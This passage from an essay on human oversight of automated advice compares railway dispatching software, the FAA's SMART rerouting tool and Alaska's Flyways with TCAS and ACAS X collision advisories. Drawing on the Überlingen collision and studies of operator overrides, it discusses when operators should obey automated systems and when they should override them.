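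This deference has a limit. If the software makes the same calculation at every junction, it could hold one freight train for 12 minutes at each of three consecutive junctions, even though each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. A dispatcher who lets the train through at the third junction is objecting to an objective function that ignores how long a train has already waited. Management needs to know about that objection, because dispatchers cannot fix the objective function by overriding individual recommendations.

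When a recommendation breaks a legal limit that is missing from the model, the dispatcher should override it at once, since nobody may break a legal limit to reduce delay. The modeller then has to add the limit and look for similar ones that are missing. If the model lacks limits on working hours for freight crews, it may lack them for passenger crews too.

A prediction error changes which plan is better only if the error is large enough. Holding the freight train remains the better plan unless it causes more than 15 minutes of delay. If the driver has just radioed that one of the two locomotives has failed and that restarting on the gradient will take 20 minutes, the dispatcher should act on that report. A dispatcher's twenty years at the junction may be good evidence that the forecasts are generally too optimistic, but that experience doesn't provide newer information about this particular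 train. If holds regularly take longer than forecast, the modeller has to correct the forecasts.

In the remaining case, a dispatcher can easily mistake a useful option for an error. The dispatcher is choosing between two holds when the software proposes slowing the freight train several kilometres before the junction, so that it arrives just as the express clears and never has to stop. The advice looks wrong because it has low conformance, meaning it differs from how the dispatcher would have solved the problem. The dispatcher should check that the message can reach the driver in time and that the change won't disrupt any train behind, and accept the advice if both hold true. Instructors can teach the technique afterwards. Sometimes the dispatcher knows the technique but the software can only choose between holds, and the modeller then has to add the option.

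Running the software again with a single change can distinguish these disagreements. If lowering the express's weight reverses the recommendation, the disagreement is about values. If entering the crew's hours reverses it, the model lacked a constraint. The software could also show that its advice would change at a weight ratio of 4, a freight delay of 15 minutes or an express delay of 2.4 minutes, so that the dispatcher would know which number to question.

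Mussi and colleagues describe rail designs in which supervisors adjust the priorities and delay thresholds themselves. This is useful for settling policy but risky in the middle of a decision, because a dispatcher can change these settings until the software recommends the plan they already preferred. The recommendation then provides no independent check on their judgement.

### SMART and the airlines

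American air traffic managers now face these questions on a national scale. On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for flights at three airports around Washington. It combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to find where too many flights will need the same airspace (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The software company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

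The FAA's AI tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, describes the aim as finding "the most optimal flight path for every flight across the country". No plan can do that for every flight at once. If thirty flights are due to pass through a single gap in a line of storms, some must wait or take a worse route, and the software needs weights to determine which. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that the first use the FAA had in mind was rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather, which also requires putting some flights ahead of others.

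An airline weighs delays differently from a tool that tries to reduce delay across the whole network. Suppose a reroute delays one flight by 10 minutes but saves three flights from other airlines 8 minutes each. Total delay falls by 14 minutes, but the first flight's dispatcher has good reason to refuse, especially if forty of its passengers have a tight connection. Neither the tool nor the dispatcher has made a mistake. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* says a shared view of the airspace will help everyone agree on the most efficient routes and departure times. It may help when the parties disagree about facts, but sharing a forecast won't resolve a disagreement about whose delay matters more.

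FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has described the agency's role in airline scheduling in different ways. He told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage traffic rather than rely on airlines to "schedule however they want", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. In October he said that SMART would not "nationalise" schedules and would only give airlines recommendations about their own, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). For now, an airline can put its own interest ahead of the network's by declining a SMART reroute.

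### Who reviews SMART's recommendations

FAA staff review every recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov. Pope says specialists at a SMART centre in Washington study the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. If they accept a reroute, the airline still has a choice.

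Each of these people may know something the others don't. A local manager might know that a trainee is about to take over the sector that would receive the extra flights, while the staffing data show only that somebody is on duty. A dispatcher knows how much fuel the aircraft has to spare. But everyone in such a chain can assume that somebody else did the checking.

Local managers would be the first to notice many missing constraints, but controllers would have to deal with the results. Their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told WWNO that it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and could not comment on how it would affect controllers. This does not show any particular fault in SMART, and Buckendorf points out that the system is for traffic managers and that controllers will still keep aircraft apart. But every reroute sends an aircraft into some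 controller's sector, and the people who work there know of limits that are not in any of the 200 data streams.

Training is supposed to help when the software has found a better plan than the manager would have considered. FedScoop reported at the launch that the FAA would train employees while it continued to test the platform. In October, House Democrats wrote that several sources had told them frontline staff heard about the tool only days in advance or not at all (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). A separate letter that month said that staff had apparently had "little to no input" into the tool's development and only limited training (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*). These are political opponents' accounts of what unnamed staff told them. Pope notes that the FAA's November update did not address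 the lawmakers' questions about safety testing and training.

### What SMART has achieved so far

On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle cruising traffic. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. This saved 30 hours of flying over 50 days, with fewer than four reroutes a day. Staff can carefully study four recommendations a day, but a busy national system would produce far more.

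The AI's recommendations would also arrive in bunches, so operators will have to review most of them when they are busiest. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports more than 200 rerouted flights nationally, and says 29 Delta flights accepted reroutes around weather in Atlanta on a single day, 4 November. If those 29 are part of the total, about a seventh of the reroutes involved one airline in one city on one day of bad weather.

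The FAA's individual examples are more striking. One reroute saved an hour, and Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* mentions a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. The agency's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told the Atlanta newspaper that the older system would often have ruled out flying in places where better weather information shows it is possible. If the weather forecast is right, such a reroute would be a better solution that a traffic manager had not considered.

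Each such saving is measured against a route the aircraft did not fly, so it depends on an estimate of how long that route would have taken. The reported averages also cover only the rerouted flights. If rerouting one flight saves it 10 minutes but delays two others by 3 minutes each, the net saving is 4 minutes.

Delta also told the newspaper that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent. This shows that local managers do sometimes refuse. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of the software's quality, because specialists had reviewed the recommendations before the facilities received them, and it does not show whether the eight refusals were right.

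MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that the FAA was still validating the tool on 1 December, when Bedford told House members at a hearing about a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. Nineteen flights to Reagan National Airport had to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find other routes. That is plausible, and it is a useful reminder that the person doesn't always have the fresher information. But Bedford was describing what the tool might have done on a single day, which he chose after the event.

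The FAA planned to validate SMART for 90 days but expanded it nationwide after 50, according to 24 House Democrats. When a committee member asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, Bedford named none. He said that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems. That separation limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, but it does not show that the recommendations are good. The separation also let the FAA rule out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November, as AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports.

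### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Air Space Intelligence built a similar tool, Flyways, for airline dispatchers, and Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how dispatchers see suggested routes, can try out other ideas and then choose. The tool and its user serve the same airline, so there should be less conflict over whose delay matters. Values can still conflict, because "the most efficient and the safest route", which an Alaska manager says dispatchers pick, combines two aims. A dispatcher who wants to pass farther from a thunderstorm than the tool suggests is giving up some efficiency for more safety.

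Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, says it took a while to convince dispatchers that the tool would not "run rogue and make weird decisions", and that they accepted it quite quickly once they saw results. This is a manager's account of his own staff, but it is plausible because a dispatcher can compare a flight's actual time and fuel with the plan within hours and find out whether a weird suggestion was an error or a good idea.

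Alaska estimates that Flyways cuts fuel use by about a million gallons a year and flying time by tens of thousands of hours. If both are annual figures, they are inconsistent, because at the rate the FAA reports for SMART, 80 gallons for 10 minutes, a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours of flying. The hours may be a total since 2021. The airline operates about 1,500 flights a day, so a million gallons a year averages less than two gallons per flight, which means that either the typical saving is tiny or few flights get one.

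Delta and United also use the company's software, so a dispatcher may soon receive a SMART reroute from the FAA and get the same route from the airline's own tool. That agreement is little evidence that the route is sound if both tools use the same weather forecast.

### A timetable tool at Avanti West Coast

Avanti West Coast, a British intercity train operator, has begun a one-year trial of timetabling software on its Anglo-Scottish and North Wales routes, Global Railway Review reports. During disruption, staff enter the speed restrictions, line closures or other incidents, and the software recommends a new, optimised timetable. The article gives no results from the trial.

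The design relies on staff to supply many of the constraints. If they forget to enter a closed platform, the system will produce the best timetable for a railway with that platform open. A missing constraint should be easier to find than in software that collects its own data, because the person who receives the plan also knows what went into it. But staff have to enter everything during a disruption, when they have the least time.

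The software also stores each scenario so that staff can reuse the plan in similar situations. This saves time and lets people improve the plan after the disruption. But the stored plan could leave out a condition it depended on. A plan that worked in March because a spare crew was at Preston may fail in November if the same line closes and no crew is there. Avanti will assess during the trial whether the tool can also help to deploy crews, which suggests that for now someone has to check separately that each recommended train has a driver.

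### When overrides help

The field evidence on overrides comes from retail, supply chains and warehouses. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

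A likely reason is that a growing product has a short and misleading sales history, so a merchant who talks to garages knows things that aren't yet in the data. The merchant has little to add for a mature product because its sales history is long. If the same holds on a railway, dispatchers' overrides should be most valuable in the weeks after a new timetable or track layout is introduced, and least valuable on ordinary days, when the software has data from thousands of similar cases.

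Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm chose the box for each order. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which made packing slower overall. They did so sometimes because they had better information and sometimes because the instructions were hard to carry out, for example when many items had to fit into a tight box in an exact arrangement.

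The researchers then changed the algorithm rather than the workers' behaviour. A learned model predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the new algorithm adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the packages the model flagged, the share that workers moved to larger boxes fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

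The difficulty of carrying out a plan matters in a control room too. A timetable that saves six minutes but requires nine telephone calls in the next four minutes is not a good plan for one dispatcher, however well it scores on the system's objective. The dispatcher's time is a constraint that modellers can easily leave out.

The size of an adjustment may also indicate whether it will help. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust the computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. A planner who makes a large change has probably heard something specific, such as news of a promotion, whereas a small change may be tinkering. Letting people adjust an algorithm slightly has been found to make them more willing to use it, but a railway that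 does this to win acceptance may get slightly worse plans.

None of this transfers directly to transport. A shop has one agreed objective, profit, so disagreements about which values matter most don't arise. A bad override in a shop or warehouse only loses a sale or wastes a box, whereas in transport rare cases can matter so much that the average is misleading. Suppose 99 of every 100 overrides add 2 minutes of delay each, and the other prevents 300 minutes of delay by keeping a train off a blocked line. Every 100 overrides then reduce delay by 102 minutes overall, but researchers whose sample missed the rare case would conclude that every override did harm.

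### Logging the reasons

An organisation that records only what happened after accepted recommendations can misjudge both the software and its dispatchers. Suppose the software always forecasts that a freight train held at the junction will lose 12 minutes, and recommends holding it because holding the express would lose 15. Half the freight trains are light and do lose 12 minutes, but the other half are heavy and lose 18. Dispatchers recognise the heavy trains and rightly override the recommendation every time. The accepted recommendations then all involve light trains, which lose exactly the forecast 12 minutes. From this record, the organisation could conclude that the forecast is perfect and that dispatchers override it half the time for no reason.

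If the log also contains forty entries that read "heavy train, slow to restart", the modeller can see that the forecast omits train weight and add it. The modeller should still test the claim, since forty dispatchers can share a false belief. The railway could hold a few heavy trains on a quiet afternoon, with no trains behind them, and time their restarts.

A useful entry contains the recommendation, the data the software had at the time, the dispatcher's own plan, the reason for the override and the result. It should also identify the software version, because an update can make old entries irrelevant. Grouping the reasons by type of disagreement helps each entry reach someone who can act on it. For example, 100 overrides in three months might include 45 about crew hours, 30 about wrong forecasts, 15 about priorities and 10 with no explanation. The modeller would handle those about crew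 hours and forecasts, and management those about priorities. After the modeller adds crew hours to the model, overrides for that reason should almost disappear. If 20 still appear in the next three months, either the correction has not worked or the working hours in the data are wrong.

Dispatchers in a hurry will pick whatever reason is at the top of the list. Asking for the reason at the end of the shift is not much better, given how badly pilots remembered the false engine-fire warning. Having dispatchers enter a short code at the time and write a sentence within the hour is probably a fair compromise. An instructor or senior dispatcher also needs to review some accepted recommendations, because overrides reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.

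Modellers may also want to train the software to predict overrides, as the Alibaba researchers did. That works well if people have practical reasons for their changes. But if dispatchers hold freight trains mainly because passengers complain more loudly, software that learns from their overrides will copy the bias, and the log will then show fewer disagreements. It is safer to treat each override as a clue that the software lacks a fact, and to add that fact.

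### Why acceptance targets backfire

An organisation that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a tool will want to see people use it. The House Democrats' November letter asked how the FAA measures both the reliability of SMART's routing recommendations and their use. Use is much easier to measure, since acceptances can be counted, and a manager could be tempted to set a target for it.

In the Atlanta figures, local managers accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. If the FAA had required facilities to accept 90 per cent, which nobody has reported it doing, those managers would have needed to accept 53. If all eight of their refusals were justified, three bad plans would have gone ahead. Managers would probably accept the plans that would harm someone else's sector or the next shift, because those are the easiest to let through.

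The target would also damage the log. The log would lose three refusals and the reasons for them, the acceptance rate would rise to 91 per cent, and the software would appear to have improved when it had not changed. People can also meet a target without following the recommendations, for example by accepting a plan and quietly altering it ten minutes later. The log would then record agreement where there was none.

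Managers have good reason to look into an operator who rejects far more advice than colleagues do. On average, the car-parts merchants' overrides lost money, and a dispatcher can be just as overconfident. But the rate is only a reason to start looking, because a dispatcher with a 75 per cent acceptance rate may work the line where the forecasts are worst. The reviewer should sample both the dispatcher's refusals and acceptances and judge, before seeing the outcomes, whether each decision was reasonable on the information available.

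Pressure can come from fear of retaliation as well as from numerical targets. The November letter also mentioned reports of possible FAA retaliation against staff who had questioned whether such a quick rollout was safe, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment. Whether or not the reports are true, employees who believe them have a motive to accept a doubtful reroute, or to refuse it and leave the reason blank.

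## Collision warnings that pilots are trained to obey

Requiring local managers to accept every SMART reroute would remove a useful check, but regulators do require airline pilots to follow one kind of automated advice. Under the Swiss rule, set out in FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots still fly the aircraft, but they must immediately follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise.

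*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last of three layers of protection. Airspace design and flight plans keep most aircraft apart, controllers deal with the conflicts that remain, and collision avoidance systems act in the final minute if both have failed. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years at present traffic levels. The rate has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, though better radar and air traffic control also contributed.

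### How two aircraft agree on opposite directions

The current collision warning system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets international rules for aviation, requires it on aircraft with more than 19 seats or weighing more than 5,700 kilograms. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that each TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic", which warns them to look out and prepare.

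If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. It calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, assuming a five-second reaction time. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps them far enough apart.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units also have to choose different directions. The unit that selects "climb" sends the other a message not to climb. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its selection.

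Suppose two jets are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from passing each other. After five seconds, one pilot descends as advised at 1,500 feet a minute, losing 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds (ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate). The jets pass 1,000 feet apart if the other pilot climbs at the same rate, as advised, 500 feet apart if the other pilot does nothing, and at the same altitude if the other pilot also descends at that rate. A pilot who acts on their own judgement instead of the advice can therefore cancel the other's correct response, and the pilot who complied has no way of knowing in time.

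### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The same controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

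| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot starts down as TCAS announces "Climb, climb" | "Descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
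| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The controller had noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation, but his instruction to descend would have moved the Tupolev away from the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Boeing to descend as well. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was coming from their left.

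The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot flying seems to have hesitated, because he briefly pulled back on the controls before the controller's second call. The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction but were also killed.

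BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes. It also found underlying causes in the practices of the controller's employer, which had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested, and in the rules for TCAS, which were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" from ICAO down to the manufacturer and the airlines. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently.

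The Tupolev's pilots had all taken TCAS training about a year and a half earlier, so lack of instruction alone doesn't explain the crew's choice. But none of them had rehearsed a whole flight, with its distractions, in a simulator, as the Boeing's pilots did regularly. The BFU's evidence cannot show that such practice would have changed the outcome, but the practice would at least have let an instructor find out safely whether the crew would follow TCAS or the controller.

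The rule is clearer now. Code7700, a pilot's website, reports that ICAO now follows the American practice of putting TCAS above air traffic control, and the Swiss rule does the same. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was descending and reversed the Boeing's advisory to a climb, but the logic of the time did not allow this. Engineers later modified the software to handle that situation. Both changes are necessary because some pilots will still manoeuvre against their advisories.

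### ACAS X: from costs to a table

TCAS consists of many hand-written rules, so changing one can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). The designated successor to TCAS, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance.

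The engineers begin with a model of how aircraft move. For each combination of the two aircraft's positions and speeds and any advisory already in force, the model gives the probability of every situation that could follow a second later. It allows for pilots who respond quickly, slowly or not as expected. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer developed the modelling of pilot responses in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* because earlier versions assumed that every pilot would respond in the same way, which could make flights less safe when pilots responded differently.

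They then assign a very large penalty to a near collision, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An advisory carries a small penalty, and reversing or strengthening it adds more. Together, these penalties form an objective function that covers only a single encounter between aircraft.

A method called dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. If $s$ is the situation and $a$ is an advisory (or none), the expected cost is

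$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost, $P$ is the probability of reaching the next situation $s'$, and the last term is the cost of the best choice from there. Because the computer has already solved the later situations, it doesn't need to list every possible sequence of events.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 10 to an advisory. Two aircraft are at almost the same height, and without an advisory there is a 2 per cent chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 200. Advising a climb cuts the chance to 0.05 per cent, for an expected penalty of 10 + 5 = 15, so the table selects a climb. One step earlier, advising a climb would leave a chance of only 0.01 per cent, for an expected penalty of 10 + 1 = 11. If the system waits, there is an even chance that the aircraft will drift safely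 apart on their own, and otherwise it can advise a climb at the next step with an expected penalty of 15. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 7.5, so the best choice is to give no advisory yet.

The real table contains the same behaviour. When two aircraft are nearly level with each other, ACAS X may delay its advisory until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

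In 2012, the calculation covered as many as 10 million situations, took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates once a second where both aircraft are likely to be, looks up the values for those positions in the table and chooses an advisory.

MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes the system as using machine learning, but the 2012 and 2013 papers describe optimisation. Engineers used radar recordings to build and test their models of air traffic, but they computed the table from stated probabilities and costs rather than training it on examples of good advisories. They can therefore change a cost and see the effect. This doesn't help the pilot in the cockpit, because nobody can retrace a table with millions of entries in five seconds. To the pilot, an ACAS X advisory is as opaque as a neural network's recommendation, and pilots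 have to obey it because of how engineers built and tested the system.

### Pilots' objections as costs

In the example, reducing the penalty for an advisory from 10 to 1 reverses the decision. Advising a climb early would then carry a total penalty of 2, compared with 3 for waiting, so the system would issue the advisory immediately. This penalty therefore determines how often pilots hear advisories, and pilots who hear too many may stop trusting them.

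Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months and nine rounds adjusting such costs. They simulated ACAS X on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued advisories, and on millions of artificial encounters. After each round, experts listed the behaviour they disliked, and the engineers changed the costs that produced it.

Reversals were one problem, because an order to descend may confuse a pilot who has just started to climb. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. The final version reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

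Pilots are also reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below, even when crossing its altitude is the safest way to avoid a collision. The first version advised crossing 54 per cent more often than TCAS, and the last version 53 per cent less often. To avoid needless disruption, the engineers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. A pilot who was about to level off would then hear "Level off" more often than an order to climb.

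These changes did not reduce safety in the simulations. With TCAS, about 3.6 near collisions remained for every 100 that would have occurred without any system. With the final ACAS X, 1.5 remained, and there were fewer than half as many alerts by the paper's main count. ACAS X strengthened its advice 6 per cent more often than TCAS because it started with gentler manoeuvres. The system's own developers made the comparison, and they assumed that pilots respond in a standard way.

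Pilots as a group still exercise judgement, but they do so before the flight, by influencing the penalties built into the system. If they find reversals confusing, engineers can make reversals rarer for everyone. A single pilot who rejects a reversal in the air may fly into another aircraft's path. Controllers had no such influence on SMART, according to their union.

### What pilots learn and what they do

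The standard response is to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, at an acceleration of about a quarter of gravity. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots must tell air traffic control immediately if an advisory takes them away from their clearance, and return to their assigned level once TCAS announces that they are clear of the conflict.

Pilots in the United States may still decline an advisory if they believe that following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. The second exception is risky because an aircraft visible from the cockpit may not be the one on the display, the international pilots' association warns, according to FlightGlobal. At Überlingen, pilots in both aircraft apparently saw the other before they collided. The association advises pilots never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction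 to an advisory. This fits the arithmetic above, in which doing nothing halved the vertical distance and going the wrong way removed it.

Few pilots get much practice with advisories outside a simulator. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, counted one advisory per 6,567 flight hours over central and western Europe, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet one about every eight years. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots who get no warning of an advisory in training tend to react better to real ones. A survey can't show that the surprise caused the better reactions, but the finding is a good reason to include a few unannounced advisories in ordinary simulator sessions. Advisories to cross another aircraft's altitude, which pilots find hardest to accept, came up in training only about 30 per cent of the time. Around 5 per cent of pilots in cases where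 nobody followed the advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

Pilots do not reliably obey collision warnings, even though they have a clear duty to do so. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection, and serviceability* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the fullest recent measurement, used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. It judged responses by a strict method, which checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, and a lenient one, which allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

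| Time after the advisory | Correct, strict method | Correct, lenient method | Right direction but too weak, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% | 28.4% |

The lenient method is fairer at eight seconds, because a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react has only three left to change the aircraft's path. By that method, about 86 per cent of pilots were at least moving the right way. But for advisories to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 33 per cent by either method, and about 5 per cent of pilots went the opposite way. If each pilot in a coordinated pair had that 5 per cent chance, at least one would go the wrong way in about one encounter in ten.

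Radar updates only every four seconds, and the study did not examine pilots' reasons, so some pilots who ignored an advisory may have had a permitted reason. In 84 per cent of encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so a refusal usually did not cancel a manoeuvre by the other aircraft. Airline pilots also did better than cargo, business and military crews. But the advisories that require the largest change of path are among those that pilots follow worst.

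Pilots' compliance matters more than the choice of software. If one pilot in ten does not respond and therefore runs the same risk as a pilot with no system, the share of near collisions that remain rises from 1.5 to about 11 per cent with ACAS X, and from 3.6 to about 13 per cent with TCAS. IATA therefore wants airlines to check their pilots' responses in recorded flight data. This is one of the few cases where an acceptance rate is a sensible measure of performance, because the rule has already established the right response.

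### When a duty to obey makes sense

Five conditions together justify the pilots' duty. The recommendations that traffic managers and train dispatchers receive meet few of them.

| Condition | Collision advisory | SMART reroute | Train order at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only seconds to act | Roughly half a minute to the closest approach, five seconds to respond | Several people review it before the flight changes route | Two minutes in the earlier example |
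| Parties who must coordinate without conferring | Two crews have to move in opposite directions | Controllers keep the aircraft apart whatever the airline decides | One dispatcher decides for both trains |
| A narrow task | Avoid a collision by changing vertical speed | Share out delay among many flights | Balance delay, connections and crew hours |
| Extensive testing | Millions of simulated encounters | National expansion after 50 days of a planned 90-day validation | Depends on the railway, and a new timetable changes the task |
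| A known error profile | Separate rates for near collisions caused and not prevented | Average savings, but no published error rate | Varies with weather, track and train type |

When operators have little time to judge a recommendation, they should be taught in advance whether to follow it, and the right choice may be to reject it. An air traffic controller may have only 15 seconds to judge a recommended heading, but obeying a program that has just failed its safety examination would still be foolish.

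The need for coordination is the strongest argument for obedience, but it applies least at a railway junction. A dispatcher who sends the regional train first also holds the express, so both trains still follow one plan, and the interlocking blocks conflicting routes if the dispatcher makes a mistake. Dispatchers in neighbouring control areas can still spoil each other's plans, for example if one holds a train for a connection when the next has planned for it to arrive on time. But they have a few minutes to telephone each other, so the railway can allow overrides and require dispatchers to tell each other about them.

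The narrow task matters because everyone in both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, so nobody has to decide whether the freighter's pilots count for less than the passengers. Deciding whether an express or a freight train goes first depends on how much weight each is given, which reasonable people dispute. A narrow task also leaves fewer facts for the model to omit. TCAS doesn't need data on when the crew's shift ends, but if train dispatching software lacked the crew's legal hours, a dispatcher required to obey it would have to hold the freight train past that limit.

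Engineers can test collision warnings thoroughly because they can define a near collision in feet and count how many occur in a simulation. They can also measure minutes of delay on a simulated railway, but if the simulation and the system being tested both lack a limit on crew hours, engineers will not discover the omission even after a million test runs.

A system with a known error profile can still make many errors. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. TCAS also causes some near collisions that would not otherwise have happened, about 1.6 for every 100 that would occur without it. Regulators can accept both kinds of error because they know roughly how often each occurs and how much harm it does. If only one advisory in five is needed, obeying every one is still right as long as ignoring a needed advisory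 is more than four times as bad as following a needless one. A needless manoeuvre usually changes an aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, while ignoring a necessary advisory could kill everyone on two aircraft. At the junction, sending the wrong train first causes a delay of some minutes whether the software or the dispatcher made the mistake, so the consequences give no general reason to prefer the software.

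The Überlingen collision shows that even a tested system can have a serious flaw. If pilots must obey such a system, somebody must keep looking for flaws and repair them, as engineers did with the missing reversal.

Some railway advice might meet all five conditions. An order to stop a train because another is on the same track is urgent and narrow, and a railway could test it thoroughly. The rule would still need exceptions, because a driver whose train is on fire should not stop in a tunnel if the train can still reach the open air.

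## Who is responsible, and what regulators require of training

A pilot who follows a collision advisory has done what the rules require, even if the advisory turns out to be needless. A train dispatcher who follows software has no such defence. A manager can ask why nobody checked a wrong recommendation that the dispatcher accepted, or ask why the railway bought the software if the dispatcher rejects a recommendation that proves right.

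Fear of these questions can change decisions. Suppose accepting wrong advice harms the railway ten times as much as rejecting right advice. The dispatcher should then accept advice only if it has at least a 0.91 chance of being right. But suppose the dispatcher also expects a mild rebuke for wrongly following the software and a rebuke three times as severe for wrongly overruling it. A dispatcher who only wants to avoid blame would use a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and so would accept advice with a 0.68 chance of being right, even though rejecting it would be better for the railway. If managers punished only wrong acceptances, the same dispatcher would do best by rejecting everything.

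### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named the operator's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator in this position takes the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

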